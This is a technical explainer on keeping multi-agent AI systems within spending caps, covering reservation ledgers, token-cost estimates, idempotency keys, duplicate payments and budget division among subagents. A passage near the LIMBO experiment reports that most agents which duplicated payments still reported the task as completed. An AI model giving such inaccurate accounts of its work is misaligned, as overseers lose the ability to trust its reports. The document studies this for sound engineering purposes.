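The sum *R* + *P* starts at zero. The ledger makes a reservation only if the new sum is at most *C*. Settlement changes the sum by *a* − *e*, which is never positive if *e* was a true maximum. In that case, only a reservation can raise the sum, so *R* + *P* ≤ *C* at all times.

Actual spending is the cost of finished calls, *R*, plus the cost so far of unfinished calls, which is at most *P*. It therefore never exceeds *C*.

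The proof relies on three premises:

- *The maximum is a true upper bound.* No call costs more than its *e*.
- *Every call passes through the ledger.* An agent with its own key to the model provider could spend money without reserving any.
- *Reported charges are accurate.* The ledger doesn't record less than the provider bills.

Khan proves a similar result in *Token Budgets* and separates the assumptions that the upper bound depends on. The input estimate must be high enough, the provider must respect the output limit, and prices must not change during the session.

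Khan also simulated a provider that reports too little, using real pairs of reservations and costs and 1,000 sessions per setting. With accurate reports, no session overspent. When the provider reported half of each charge, 666 sessions overspent, and average spending was 14% over the cap. When it reported a fifth, every session overspent, by 138% on average. Correcting the ledger against the true bill after every three calls cut that average to 23%, but 593 sessions still overspent.

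This fault can happen even when the provider is honest. Khan cites four issue reports from Pydantic AI, an agent framework, about missing or wrong usage figures. If the harness cancels a response halfway through, the provider may also never send the final usage figure. In such cases, the ledger can record the whole reservation as spent. A ledger that did this for every call wouldn't need charge reports, but it would use up the budget much sooner.

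### The highest possible cost of a model call

Model providers usually charge one price for input tokens, which make up the request, and another for output tokens, which the model generates. Leaving aside separate fees for services such as web search, the most a call can cost is

*e* = input price × largest possible input + output price × output limit

Suppose input costs $3 per million tokens and output costs $15. A call with 10,000 input tokens and an output limit of 4,000 needs a reservation of 9 cents, 3 for the input and 6 for the output. If the answer is 500 tokens long, the call costs 3.75 cents and the ledger releases the other 5.25.

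#### Hidden reasoning

On OpenAI's and Anthropic's services, a team that reserves enough money for the whole output limit has also covered hidden reasoning, according to the providers' current documentation. OpenAI's *Create a model response* describes the output limit as an upper bound that includes reasoning tokens, and Anthropic's *Steering thinking* calls its limit a hard cap on thinking and answer combined. This contradicts, for these two providers, Khan's warning that output limits don't cover hidden reasoning and that a reservation based on them could therefore be too low.

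Hidden reasoning makes the bound too low if the team bases its estimate on the text it can see. In one of Anthropic's examples, a response uses 348 output tokens, 312 of them for thinking. An estimate based on the remaining 36 would be almost ten times too low. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* likewise warns that developers cannot see reasoning tokens but are still billed for them.

Settings that control how much a model reasons are not safe upper bounds either. Anthropic calls its "effort" setting soft guidance. Some Claude models also accept a thinking budget, which Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes as "a target rather than a strict cap". Khan's library uses such a budget to calculate the reasoning part of a reservation, which may therefore be too small. Reserving for the full output limit is safer. In *thinkingLevel*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports that a Gemini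 model generated about 64,000 thinking tokens on trivial prompts with its thinking level set to "low".

Even a hard limit works only if the provider's software enforces it. Dediu reported in *`max_output_tokens` isn't respected when using `gemini-2.5-flash` model* that Gemini 2.5 Flash ignored an output limit of one token. Someone replying in the thread acknowledged the fault and later announced a fix. Before the fix, a ledger that relied on the limit could have let agents overspend.

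Anthropic points out that the limit applies to each request separately. An agent that uses tools may make many requests before it finishes a turn, so the harness should make a new reservation for each one.

Lowering the output limit makes reservations smaller but can waste money. *Responses API* (2026), a report on OpenAI's developer forum, describes calls in which reasoning used up the entire limit and the model returned no message. The user pays for the reasoning and may have to repeat the call with a higher limit.

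#### Estimating the input

The input exists before the call, but a harness that prices only the text it sends can miss what the provider adds. OpenAI inserts earlier messages if a request refers to a stored conversation, and its more detailed way of reading files can use more input tokens. Anthropic adds a system prompt when thinking is active and may charge for thinking from earlier turns as input.

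Khan compared three ways of estimating a call's cost:

| Method | Reservation compared with actual cost | Added delay per call |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the request in bytes, with a safety margin | 2.5 times (median), 6.2 times (mean) | None |
| An adaptive version of the byte count | 2.1 times (median) | None |
| Direct token count | 1.0 to 1.1 times | 0.9 to 1.7 seconds |

Counting bytes works because a token of ordinary text takes at least one byte. For Anthropic's models, Khan doubles the estimate. Without doubling, the worst estimate was too low by a factor of 1.88, for requests with nested tool descriptions, so doubling leaves little margin. Khan found no underestimates in 243 test cases not used to tune the estimators.

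The direct count avoids most of the excess but adds a delay of a second or more. OpenAI's *Get input token counts* describes a service that counts the input tokens in a request, including any stored conversation. The harness can get the count before it contacts the ledger, so other agents don't have to wait for it.

A ratio close to 1 is unlikely for every kind of work, because counting the input doesn't reveal how long the answer will be. In the 9-cent example, the input count was exact, but the reservation was still 2.4 times the actual cost.

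Estimates based on past bills can also become outdated. AWS's *Adaptive thinking* warns that moving an application from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to a newer model may add charges for thinking tokens, even if the application's requests don't change. Reserving enough money for the full output limit would still cover these charges, provided the team also updated its prices.

### What caution costs

Suppose the cap is $100, and every call reserves $10 but really costs $2. The budget could pay for 50 calls at once, yet only ten can start, because their reservations fill the cap. When all ten finish, the ledger has recorded $20 and can admit eight more. If the agents keep working in batches, the batches shrink:

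10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1

That makes 46 calls in 13 batches, at a total cost of $92. The ledger refuses the next call because the remaining $8 can't cover a $10 reservation. In general, the number of calls that can run at once is (*C* − *R*) / *e*, rounded down. High estimates therefore slow the agents increasingly as the money runs out, and can leave almost a full reservation's worth of money unspent.

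Without settlement, the loss would be much greater, because the ledger would count the first ten calls as using the full $100 and stop the agents after they had spent $20.

Khan saw a similar effect after adding reservations to Rig, an agent framework written in Rust. The agent had 40 tasks and a spending cap of 5 cents. It completed 22 tasks for 4.04 cents, and the ledger refused the other 18. The average task cost about 0.18 cents but reserved 5.64 times that, or slightly more than a cent. The remaining 0.96 cents would have paid for about five more tasks, but it couldn't cover another reservation.

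### One agent, then three

Khan first tested reservations on a single agent that had a 2-cent spending cap and kept retrying a failed task. Of five existing controls, three limited the number of steps and two added up costs after each call. All five let the agent overspend in all 30 runs. Khan's Rust library, which reserves money before each call, allowed no overspending.

For an agent that makes one call at a time, the Rust library had no advantage over a four-line Python counter with the same cost estimates, which also had no overruns in 30 runs. Such an agent's calls can't race each other, so the counter only needs to check the maximum cost before each call.

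The second experiment gave three subagents one budget and started them together. Each subagent made one call to claude-haiku-4-5. The harness estimated that a call would cost 31 thousandths of a cent, and in most conditions it actually cost 23. Khan ran each design 30 times. The table gives amounts in thousandths of a cent:

| Design | Cap | Runs that overspent | Calls allowed per run | Average spending |
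|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python counter without a lock | 60 | 30 of 30 | 3 | 69 |
| Python counter with a lock and reservations | 60 | 0 of 30 | 1 | 23 |
| Rust budget split into three | 60 | 0 of 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Rust budget split into three | 100 | 0 of 30 | 3 | 69 |
| Shared Rust budget with a lock and reservations | 60 | 0 of 30 | 1 | 1 |

Without a lock, all three subagents checked the budget before any had recorded a cost. Each found enough money, and together they spent 69 against a cap of 60.

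The locked counter allowed only one call because two reservations of 31 total 62, which exceeds the limit. It refused the other two subagents outright, which was stricter than necessary. If they had waited for the first call to settle at 23, a second call would have fit, because 23 + 31 is 54.

Splitting the budget of 60 among three subagents gave each 20, less than the 31 it needed to reserve, so none could make its call. This is an extreme case of escrow's drawback. With a budget of 100, each share was large enough and all three calls ran.

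Some zeros in the table are stronger evidence than others. Three calls cost 69, so no design could have overspent the cap of 100. The test of the shared Rust budget used a much shorter prompt that cost 1 per call, so spending would have stayed under 60 even without a lock. Khan acknowledges that this prompt was different. The locked Python counter and the split budget of 60 provide stronger evidence because each prevented calls that would have exceeded the cap.

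Running each design 30 times also added little information beyond a single run, because Khan set the model to give nearly identical answers every time. The runs show how the fault works but not how often it occurs. In a separate test of 160 runs with more varied answers, Khan's reservations allowed no overspending.

### A budget that the program cannot copy

Khan also tested the unlocked counter with different caps. It overspent at caps of 50 and 60, but not at 69 or 100, which were enough to cover all three calls. A team that tested its program only with a generous budget would miss the mistake. Khan's Rust library is designed to expose it before the program runs.

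It does so through affine ownership, a rule that a program may use a value at most once. In Rust, each value has one owner. When a program passes a value to a function, ownership usually moves with it, and the program can't use the old name again. A programmer can make a type copyable, but Khan's budget type is not.

Suppose a variable called `team` holds a $100 budget. The program splits it into `a` and `b`, with $50 each, and gives one to each agent. The split consumes `team`, so the program won't compile if a later line spends from it. Spending also consumes the old budget and returns a new one with the remaining money.

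To test this, Khan wrote three faulty programs. The first gave the same budget to two subagents, the second copied a budget, and the third used the original budget after splitting it. The compiler rejected all three. A Python programmer can make the same mistakes and find out only when the agents overspend.

The rule is "at most once" because a program may discard a budget without spending it. Discarding a budget loses the unspent money but can't push spending over the cap.

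Affine ownership protects the bookkeeping inside one program, but not a budget that several programs share. Even there, code that is allowed to create budgets can still create a new one, and the compiler can't detect a cost estimate that is too low. Few teams could adopt the method directly, since none of the 21 frameworks in Khan's catalogue is written in Rust. For most teams, a lock around the reservation or a conditional update in a database is more practical.

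### Checks that hold nothing, and calls with no answer

A product may check a call's maximum cost beforehand without reserving that amount. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a design for a runtime that controls what agents can do, separates checking from reserving. A preflight check rejects an operation that can't fit within the budget but sets nothing aside, so two agents can both pass it and together exceed the budget.

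Agent libOS stores its reservations in a database before it contacts the provider, so they survive a crash. If the program stops after sending a request but before receiving a reply, on restart it finds an open reservation for a call that may or may not have run.

How the runtime settles the reservation depends on what it can establish:

- If it can show that the call never started, it releases the whole reservation.
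- If it knows how much the call used, it records that amount.
- If the call may have run and no better measurement is available, it records the maximum.

Suppose the lost call had a $10 reservation and really cost $2. Recording $10 wastes $8 of the budget, but releasing the reservation would leave $2 of spending unrecorded, and other agents could then exceed the cap. Zhang doesn't treat a timeout as proof that a call failed to run. (Returning money after a timeout causes further trouble when agents divide a budget among themselves.)

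Agent libOS applies these rules to calls and tokens, but Zhang notes that its counters don't measure money. One reason is that the runtime may contact the provider several times for what it counts as one call. In one set of tests, 189 calls took 195 attempts. If the provider could bill for each attempt, a dollar ledger would have to reserve enough for all of them.

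## Retries and duplicate actions

When a payment request gets no reply, a ledger can record the maximum cost, but the harness still has to decide whether to resend the request. If it resends and both requests go through, the team pays twice. A $60 reservation covers only one $60 payment, so a duplicate can push spending over the cap even if the ledger's arithmetic is correct.

### What a timeout can mean

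A request that gets no reply may have failed, may have succeeded with only the reply lost, or may still be on its way. This is called an uncertain outcome, because the harness can't tell which of these happened. The harness needs to resend a failed request, but resending in the other two cases would repeat the action. Checking whether the action has happened can't rule out a request that is still on its way, because that request hasn't had any effect yet. AWS's *Ensuring idempotency* warns developers that a timeout can come after the service has already made the change. An error message can also mislead, because a service may complete a payment and then fail while preparing its reply.

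A message queue, which stores requests and passes them on, can deliver a request twice even when the sender sees only a normal success.

### At most once, at least once, exactly once

A harness that never retries a request gets an at-most-once guarantee, meaning the action may not happen but won't happen twice. If the harness instead keeps sending the request until it receives a confirmation, it gets an at-least-once guarantee, and the action may be repeated. According to AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent*, both guarantees are fairly simple to provide, and exactly-once is harder.

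One of AWS's toolkits for long-running programs repeats an interrupted step by default. For charging a payment card, AWS recommends at-most-once execution with retries turned off. This is also safe for a spending cap, since a payment that is never made can't exceed the cap, but it is a poor choice for refunds because an interrupted refund might never reach the customer.

"Exactly once" usually means that a request takes effect once, even if it arrives several times. Confluent, which sells software built on the message system Kafka, cautions that such claims may not account for failures in programs outside the system. For example, a queue might record each message exactly once, but the email tool that reads from it might crash and send the same email twice.

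Some actions are idempotent, meaning that repeating them immediately changes nothing further. "Close this ticket" is idempotent and "charge $60" is not. But *Paper review* (2016), a discussion of a system called RIFL, points out that combining idempotent actions with at-least-once delivery does not provide exactly-once semantics. For instance, an agent might set a team's budget to $100 but not receive the reply. A manager then lowers the budget to $50. If the harness repeats "set the budget to $100", it undoes the manager's change.

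### How an idempotency key works

An idempotency key is an identifier that the harness sends with a request so that the receiver carries it out at most once, however often it arrives. The receiver keeps a record of each key and handles a request as follows:

1. If the key is new, it marks the key as in progress, carries out the action and saves the reply.
2. If the key is in progress, it refuses the request for now.
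3. If the key is finished, it returns the saved reply without acting again.

In the budget example, the repeated request would get the old reply, and the manager's $50 would stand.

The receiver must look up the key and claim it in one atomic step, or two simultaneous copies of a request can both run, as they could with Better Auth's one-time codes. It must also save the result atomically with the action, because a crash between the two leaves a false record:

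| Order of steps | State after a crash in between | What a retry does |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, then save the key | Payment made, no key | Pays again |
| Save the key as finished, then pay | Key saved, no payment | Reports success, though nobody has paid |

If the receiver's own database holds the money, one transaction can cover both steps, but it can't include an outside payment. *Implementing Stripe-like Idempotency Keys in Postgres*, a programming guide, uses the example of an app that books rides and charges customers through Stripe, a payment company. The app commits its own changes in stages and records its progress with each commit, so a retry resumes from the last completed stage. The charge is a separate stage, and the guide recommends that the app send Stripe a second key for it.

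If the app's server crashes, its claim on the ride expires and a retry can take over. The claim can also expire when the server is only slow, and then two servers are working on the same ride. As long as both send Stripe the same key, the customer pays once. AWS likewise tells services to pass keys on to every service they call, but the protection ends at the first service that ignores them.

RIFL, by Lee, Park and colleagues, solves a related problem in large storage systems, where data can move between servers. It stores the record of a completed request with the data that request changed and moves the two together, so a retry that reaches the new server still finds the record.

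#### Choosing and keeping keys

Each intended action needs its own key, reused for every attempt at that action. Two subagents that each buy a $60 item would use different keys, so the service would not confuse the purchases the way Citibank's system reportedly confused identical withdrawals. AWS advises against using the time as a key, because two clients may send requests at the same moment. The harness should store the key before the first attempt, or a crash could leave it unable to repeat the request safely.

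Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes a working system that saves the first reply for each idempotency key and rejects a repeat request if its details, such as the amount, differ from the original.

First, Stripe may delete a key once it is at least 24 hours old, and reusing a deleted key starts a new request. An agent that resumes a stored job two days later and retries a payment could therefore pay again.

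Stripe also saves failures, so if the first attempt ended in an internal error, every retry with that key returns the same error. Retrying with a new key would create a duplicate if the charge had gone through before the error, so the agent should look up the charge first. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* explains that errors raised before the action begins, such as an invalid parameter, leave no saved result, so the agent can correct the request and try again.

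### Why checking before a retry is not enough

If a service doesn't accept keys, an agent can check whether the action has happened and repeat it only if it hasn't. Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that this can't guarantee that the action happens exactly once when the original request may still be on its way and nobody knows how long it could take.

The proof compares two situations that begin with the same timeout. In one, the original request never runs. In the other, it runs after a delay *δ*. Let *T* be the time within which the agent is certain to finish the job in the first situation, and let *λ* be how long a completed action takes to show up in a search. Proposition 1 states that the agent will produce a duplicate in the second situation whenever

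*δ* > *T* + *λ*

In this example, an agent waits ten minutes before it checks and retries a $60 payment. For simplicity, we assume completed payments show up at once, so *λ* is zero.

| Minutes after the timeout | What the agent does | Paid, if the first request never runs | Paid, if it runs after 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starts waiting | $0 | $0 |
| 10 | Checks the account and finds no payment | $0 | $0 |
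| 10 | Sends the payment again | $60 | $60 |
| 15 | Nothing, because it has finished | $60 | $120 |

In the first situation, only a second request can complete the job, so an agent that is certain to finish must send one. The agent can't tell the two situations apart before then, so it sends a second request in both. In the second situation, the original request then arrives as well. If the agent waits an hour instead of ten minutes, the same thing happens when the original takes more than an hour.

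Retrying only some of the time does not help either. By the same reasoning, an agent that finishes the job with probability *q* in the first situation duplicates it with probability at least *q* in the second. This is another time-of-check to time-of-use fault, because the agent's check is correct when it is made, but the original request changes the answer afterwards.

The proposition doesn't apply if the service guarantees that no request takes longer than a known time Δ. The agent can then wait for Δ + *λ* and check once. Li notes that few services publish such a limit.

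Keys remove the problem if, as Proposition 2 assumes, the service runs the request for each key at most once, returns the original result for repeats and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. The agent can then keep sending the request with the same key until it gets a reply. This ensures that at least one copy takes effect, and the shared key ensures that at most one does. In the example, the original request would still arrive at minute 15, but the service would recognize its key and take no more money.

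### An experiment with 25,930 runs

Li also built LIMBO, a set of six simulated services for tasks such as billing customers, sending email and deploying software. It can introduce twelve kinds of fault, and it keeps a hidden record of every action that took effect. Li ran nine models through 25,930 episodes, using a minimal harness and three production ones: GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and OpenAI's Codex CLI. A duplicate counted even if the agent later refunded it.

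The table shows how often agents duplicated an action after four of these faults. It leaves out one older model that didn't complete the full set of tests.

| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| It ran, and the reply got lost | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| It ran, and the service reported an error | Error | 8% | 47% |
| It ran 90 seconds after the agent sent it | Timeout | 56% | About 70% |
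| The network delivered it twice | Success | 74% | 75% |

Frontier models handled a lost reply almost perfectly because they checked before retrying. When the request was still on its way, checking first led them to repeat it. Capability made some difference in that case, with duplicate rates ranging from 25% for gpt-6-astra to 72% for grok-4.7. It made almost no difference under double delivery, where the agent has nothing to react to and only a key sent in advance can help.

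These percentages measure duplicate actions after faults that LIMBO introduced deliberately, so they don't show how often agents duplicate actions in ordinary use. The 74% also depends heavily on Li's choice of services, where only two of the eleven kinds of action that needed a key accepted one. The results may be too favourable, because every task told the agent to do each thing exactly once. When Li removed that sentence, duplicates from late requests rose from 58% to 71% across the six models in that test.

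#### Waiting, and asking a person

All 123 agents that waited at least a minute after a late request before retrying still produced a duplicate, nearly always because the service was slow to list completed actions. An email that goes out after 90 seconds and takes another two minutes to appear in the Sent folder doesn't show up there for three and a half minutes, so an agent that waits two minutes from the timeout may well check too early.

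Li then had the harness do the waiting and compared the results with results from services that accepted keys for every action that needed one. The original request always ran after 90 seconds in one version and after anywhere from 40 seconds to two hours in the other. The table gives the share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once.

| Method | Fixed delay | Variable delay | Average episode with variable delay |
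|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides for itself | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait five minutes, then check | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait an hour, then check | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys available | 91% | 92% | 0.9 minutes |
| Keys available, and the harness attaches them | 93% | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

Waiting did slightly better than keys when the delay was short and known, but when the delay varied, even an hour's wait did worse, which is consistent with Proposition 1.

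Agents also did better without a list of past actions, duplicating 13% of actions on services that offered no list and about 30% on services that did. Without a list, frontier agents usually asked a human operator, who in LIMBO could see what had happened and always told the truth. Real operators may know less, but an incomplete list can still be worse than none if an agent relies on it instead of asking.

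A safety feature caused a similar problem for gpt-6-sol. When the model was told that Li's harness would verify each action before allowing a retry, it asked the operator less often and retried more, and its duplicates from late requests rose from 50% to 71%. The harness's check couldn't detect requests still in transit either.

#### What keys changed

Li changed only the services and their descriptions, so that every action that needed a key accepted one. The duplicate rate across four models fell from 28% to 4%. The agents attached keys in 98% of episodes without being instructed to.

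The remaining duplicates came from misuse. After a late request, agents reused the original key in 432 retries, and none of those produced a duplicate. In 56 others, the first attempt had no key, so the service could not match the two, and 68% produced duplicates. Twice an agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both times the action happened twice. A harness can prevent this by assigning one key to each intended action and overriding whatever the model supplies. (An approval system that issues a fresh token for each retry creates a similar problem.)

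The choice of harness had little effect on duplicates. Duplicate rates on the original services ranged from 26% to 30% across the four harnesses, and in a test of gpt-5.6-sol with keys available, none of the four produced duplicates. But when Li added automatic retries hidden from the model, the share of episodes with every action done exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, because the harness repeated actions before the model could check.

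In 90% of the 1,279 main-experiment episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. Some of these agents had no way of knowing about the duplicate, since double delivery looks like success and a late request may run after the agent has written its report. A team with a spending cap therefore can't rely on agents' reports to find double payments and has to compare its ledger with the payment service's own records.

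### One payment, several deliveries

Sellers face the opposite problem when they deliver several times for one payment. This can happen with x402, a protocol for paying by web request that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase released in May 2025. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that x402 had handled about 130 million transactions by May 2026.

A purchase works like this:

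1. An agent requests something, such as a weather forecast, and the seller's server replies with a price.
2. The agent signs a payment authorization and sends the request again with the authorization attached.
3. The server asks an outside service, called a facilitator, to verify the signature and the buyer's balance. This takes milliseconds.
4. The facilitator settles the payment, which in x402 means moving the money on a blockchain. This takes longer.

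Some servers deliver after step 3. Several requests carrying the same authorization can then pass verification before the first one settles. The blockchain accepts each fixed-price authorization only once, so the seller delivers several times and receives one payment. An automatic retry can cause this without any dishonesty, because it sends the same authorization again.

Ling and colleagues tested this with their own shop on Coinbase's official facilitator. In each of 50 rounds, they sent 20 simultaneous requests with one authorization. In three rounds, the shop delivered twice for one payment. With so few rounds, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 17%.

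In *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, Li, Wang and Wang (2026; a different Li) found a much larger effect on a public test server. They sent 1,000 simultaneous copies of one payment, worth a tenth of a cent in test money. In the worst round, the server delivered 248 times for one payment. The two tests don't give a typical rate, because they used different servers and very different numbers of requests, and the second result is a maximum. They do show that the outcome depends on how the seller implemented the protocol. In a local test by Li and colleagues, a server that kept no record of used payments delivered for every copy, with up to 50 copies sent. Recording each payment's identifier stopped the duplicates.

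A seller can't find these losses on the blockchain, where Ling and colleagues saw no duplicate payments. The extra deliveries appear only in the server's own logs.

#### Repairs on the seller's side

Both analyses recommend claiming each payment in one atomic step before delivery. Ling and colleagues propose that the facilitator mark an authorization as pending so that only the first request can proceed. Li and colleagues propose that the seller's server claim the payment together with the item it pays for, which also stops a buyer from using one payment for two different items. In both designs, the payment's identifier serves as an idempotency key.

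The server must keep its record of a payment for longer than the payment remains valid. Li and colleagues prove that a replay within the record's lifetime can't succeed if the server also rejects payments above a maximum age, and that maximum is shorter than the record's lifetime. Stripe's description of its 24-hour keys doesn't include such a rule, so the sender has to avoid retrying after the key expires.

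Sellers can also settle before delivering, but this is slower. It is also harder when the price depends on the work, as with AI services that charge by the token. For these, x402 has a scheme in which the buyer authorizes a maximum and the seller collects the actual cost afterwards. In a test by Ling and colleagues, 50 simultaneous requests all passed a check against the same allowance, which could have paid for about ten of them at their average cost. The service answered all 50 and collected payment for four. The blockchain enforced the buyer's cap, but the seller had relied on a balance it hadn't reserved. Ling and colleagues propose holding the maximum in a temporary account before the work starts and refunding whatever isn't used, much like the reservations a team makes for its own agents.

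If a seller rejects every repeated request, an honest agent that pays but never receives the reply would be refused when it retries. The seller could avoid this by saving the response and returning it to the same buyer, as Stripe does.

The buyer can also be unsure whether a payment went through. Ling and colleagues describe facilitators that stop waiting and report a failed payment while the blockchain is still processing it. If the agent believes the report and signs a new authorization, both payments can go through, as they did when LIMBO's agents made up a new key. Retrying with the original authorization is safer for a fixed-price purchase, because the blockchain will accept it only once.

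## Dividing a budget among subagents

When a payment gets no reply, a ledger can keep the money set aside until someone finds out whether the payment went through. This is harder when a parent agent has divided its budget among subagents, because another subagent may need the same money in the meantime.

Current models differ widely in how often they start subagents. On *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of accounting tasks, Claude Fable 5 started subagents in 89% of its runs and averaged 4.9 per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 started them in only 12% to 13% of runs. The same budget may therefore have to cover about five subagents with one model and none with another.

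### The allocation rule

The basic rule is that the subagents' budgets must not add up to more than their parent's. If the parent has *B* and gives its subagents *b*₁ to *b*ₙ, then

*b*₁ + … + *b*ₙ ≤ *B*

A subagent that starts subagents of its own applies the same rule to its share, so no level of the tree can hand out more than it received.

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes three ways to choose the shares. The parent can divide the money equally, divide it by the estimated difficulty of each task, or let subagents request amounts and cap what they get. The scheme also holds back a reserve, typically 10% to 15% of the budget, and returns a subagent's unused money to a common pool when it finishes. With $100, a 10% reserve, and equal shares, three subagents would get $30 each. If the first finishes after spending $12, its unused $18 joins the $10 reserve in the pool, for a total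 of $28.

The parent's own spending must also fit within its budget. A parent that gives away its whole $100 and then pays $5 for a model call breaks the limit, even though the shares add up correctly. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (Talluri, Anne and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts the parent's own use together with the shares. Its system checks a whole plan against this rule before making any model call, and applies the rule to six quantities, including tokens, calls and seconds. In the paper's example, three subagents' shares use up all 100 of the parent's calls, so the plan is valid only if the parent makes none itself.

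The proof assumes that every tool call has a fixed cost. If costs vary, it guarantees only that *expected* spending stays within the budget, so a team with expected spending of $95 can still spend $120 in an unlucky run.

The code that divides the budget also has to reject invalid amounts. An early version of *Concordat* (2026), a software library for running agents, accepted negative amounts, so a parent agent with $100 could give a subagent −$50 and end up with $150. The next version fixed this.

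Some systems set ceilings instead of dividing a balance. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), budget ceilings can only decrease as one agent delegates to another. Under that rule alone, a parent with $100 could start two subagents with ceilings of $60 each, and together they could spend $120. The system must therefore also keep a running total, which the infrastructure does in *Bounded Agents*.

Subagents can also share one ledger. *FactGate* (2026), a gateway that limits how much data agents can see, charges all of a task's subagents to one ledger, so starting more of them creates no extra allowance. However, a second top-level task for the same user gets a new ledger. Khan tested a shared pool of 5 cents with four subagents. Together they spent 4 cents, but access was first come, first served, and they got 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls. Fixed shares would have protected the slower subagents, at the risk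 of leaving money unused.

### An agent that used 56,000 of its 40,000 tokens

Ye and Tan tested the allocation rule on a team of three agents: a Researcher, an Analyzer and a Reporter. The team worked on 50 research topics, with up to 100,000 tokens for each. The agents' shares did not add up to more than the total in any of the 50 trials, but in one trial an agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it.

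These results are consistent because the allocation rule limits the agents' shares, not their spending. If the other two agents had held the remaining 60,000 tokens and used them all, the team would have spent 116,000 without breaking the rule. A 15% reserve would have reduced that to 101,000. The 50 trials without a breach mainly confirm that the code checking the shares worked.

Like the spending meters described earlier, the monitor checks only between actions, so it can't stop an action already under way. If the monitor ran after every action, the last action must have used at least 16,000 tokens. Ye and Tan acknowledge this weakness. A reservation for each call would remove it.

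### Three payments from two units

Even if every subagent reserves money before paying and no payment exceeds its reservation, the team can still overspend by returning money too early. In *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, Zhu and Wang give an example with a budget of two units, each of which covers one payment.

| Step | Event | Units free to spend | Payments made |
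|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The parent gives one unit each to subagents A and B | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | B spends its unit | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | A reserves its unit and sends a payment request, but gets no reply | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | The harness stops waiting, declares A dead and returns A's unit to the parent | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | B receives the returned unit and spends it | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | A's original payment goes through | 0 | 3 |

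The shares never added up to more than two units. The mistake was in step 4, where the harness treated a timeout as proof that the payment had failed.

Idempotency keys would not have prevented the third payment, because A and B were making different payments, each with its own key, and nobody retried anything.

Other designs also return money when a subagent stops. In *L3M* (2026), a parent lends its children "fuel" and gets a child's loan back when the child retires. This is safe only if nothing the child started can still use fuel. *L3M* proves a budget bound only for one batch of loans at a time, so the bound doesn't by itself cover fuel that a parent gets back and lends again.

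### Six states for a unit of budget

Zhu and Wang prevent the third payment by keeping every unit in exactly one of six states.

| State | Meaning | Where the unit can go next |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Its owner can spend it | Reserved or in transit |
| In transit | It is moving from one agent's records to another's | Available, to one of the two |
| Reserved | Its owner has set it aside for a request that has not gone out | Quarantined, or back to available |
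| Quarantined | The request may have gone out, and the outcome is unknown | Committed, available or forfeited |
| Committed | It has paid for something | Nowhere |
| Forfeited | The team has written it off | Nowhere |

At every moment,

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

In the example, A's unit moves to quarantine in step 3 and stays there after the timeout. The ledger then shows one committed and one quarantined unit. When B asks for more units, none are available. If A's payment goes through, that unit becomes committed, and the team has made two payments with two units.

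The equation alone would not have prevented the overspend. In the faulty version, the timeout moved A's unit from quarantine to available, so the sum was still two, but the third payment had no unit to cover it. Zhu and Wang therefore also require every real payment to have its own committed, quarantined or forfeited money. If the equation and this requirement both hold, the cost of confirmed payments plus the most that uncertain ones could cost never exceeds the budget.

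A unit can leave quarantine in three ways. If a receipt from the payment service confirms the payment, the actual cost becomes committed and the rest becomes available again. If the service proves that the payment has not happened and never will, the whole amount becomes available again. If neither is possible, an administrator can forfeit the money, which then stays forfeited even if a receipt arrives later.

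Reserved and quarantined money need separate states so that, after a crash, the program can tell which money is safe to release. If it crashes while money is only reserved, its records show that no request went out, and it can release the money when it restarts. For this to work, the program must save the move to quarantine before it sends the request. A crash between those two steps locks up money for a payment that was never sent, but with the opposite order, a crash could leave a real payment with no money set aside for it.

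### Transfers that go missing

Moving money between subagents causes a similar problem when they keep their records in separate databases. Suppose subagent A sends subagent B a message transferring $5 and gets no acknowledgement. If A takes the money back but B has already received it, both have the same $5. If A resends the message and B counts both messages as new money, B has $10.

In Zhu and Wang's protocol, A first removes the $5 from its own balance and marks it as in transit, so neither side can spend it. The transfer has an identifier and a shared record of its outcome, which starts as "pending" and can change only once, to "accepted" or "cancelled". The identifier works like an idempotency key, so a repeated message doesn't credit B twice. A can take the money back only by changing the record to "cancelled" before B accepts. If A can't reach the record, the $5 stays in transit until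 A can.

### Epochs and returning workers

A subagent that seems to have stopped may only have lost its connection. If the harness gives its remaining money to a replacement, the original can reconnect and keep spending money that is now allocated to the replacement.

To prevent this, each share has an epoch, a number that the harness raises each time it reassigns the share. Before reassigning A's share, the harness raises the epoch from 1 to 2 at the gateway, which every payment passes through. From then on, the gateway refuses new requests from epoch 1. The gateway has to apply this check itself, because if only the harness's database held the new number, the gateway could still accept a request from A.

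The new epoch also helps to resolve uncertain payments. Before the change, even if a gateway had no record of A's payment, the request could still arrive and be accepted. After the change, the gateway will refuse the request if it arrives. The harness can therefore release the money from quarantine once it has proof that the gateway never accepted the payment earlier.

Raising the epoch doesn't cancel payments that the gateway has already accepted, so it doesn't release quarantined money by itself. The harness must also wait until every payment and transfer from epoch 1 has a final outcome. If A held $25, of which $10 is in quarantine, the replacement can't have the other $15 until someone settles or forfeits the $10. A subagent that is still in contact could hand back its $15 immediately as an ordinary transfer.

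### When two branches meet

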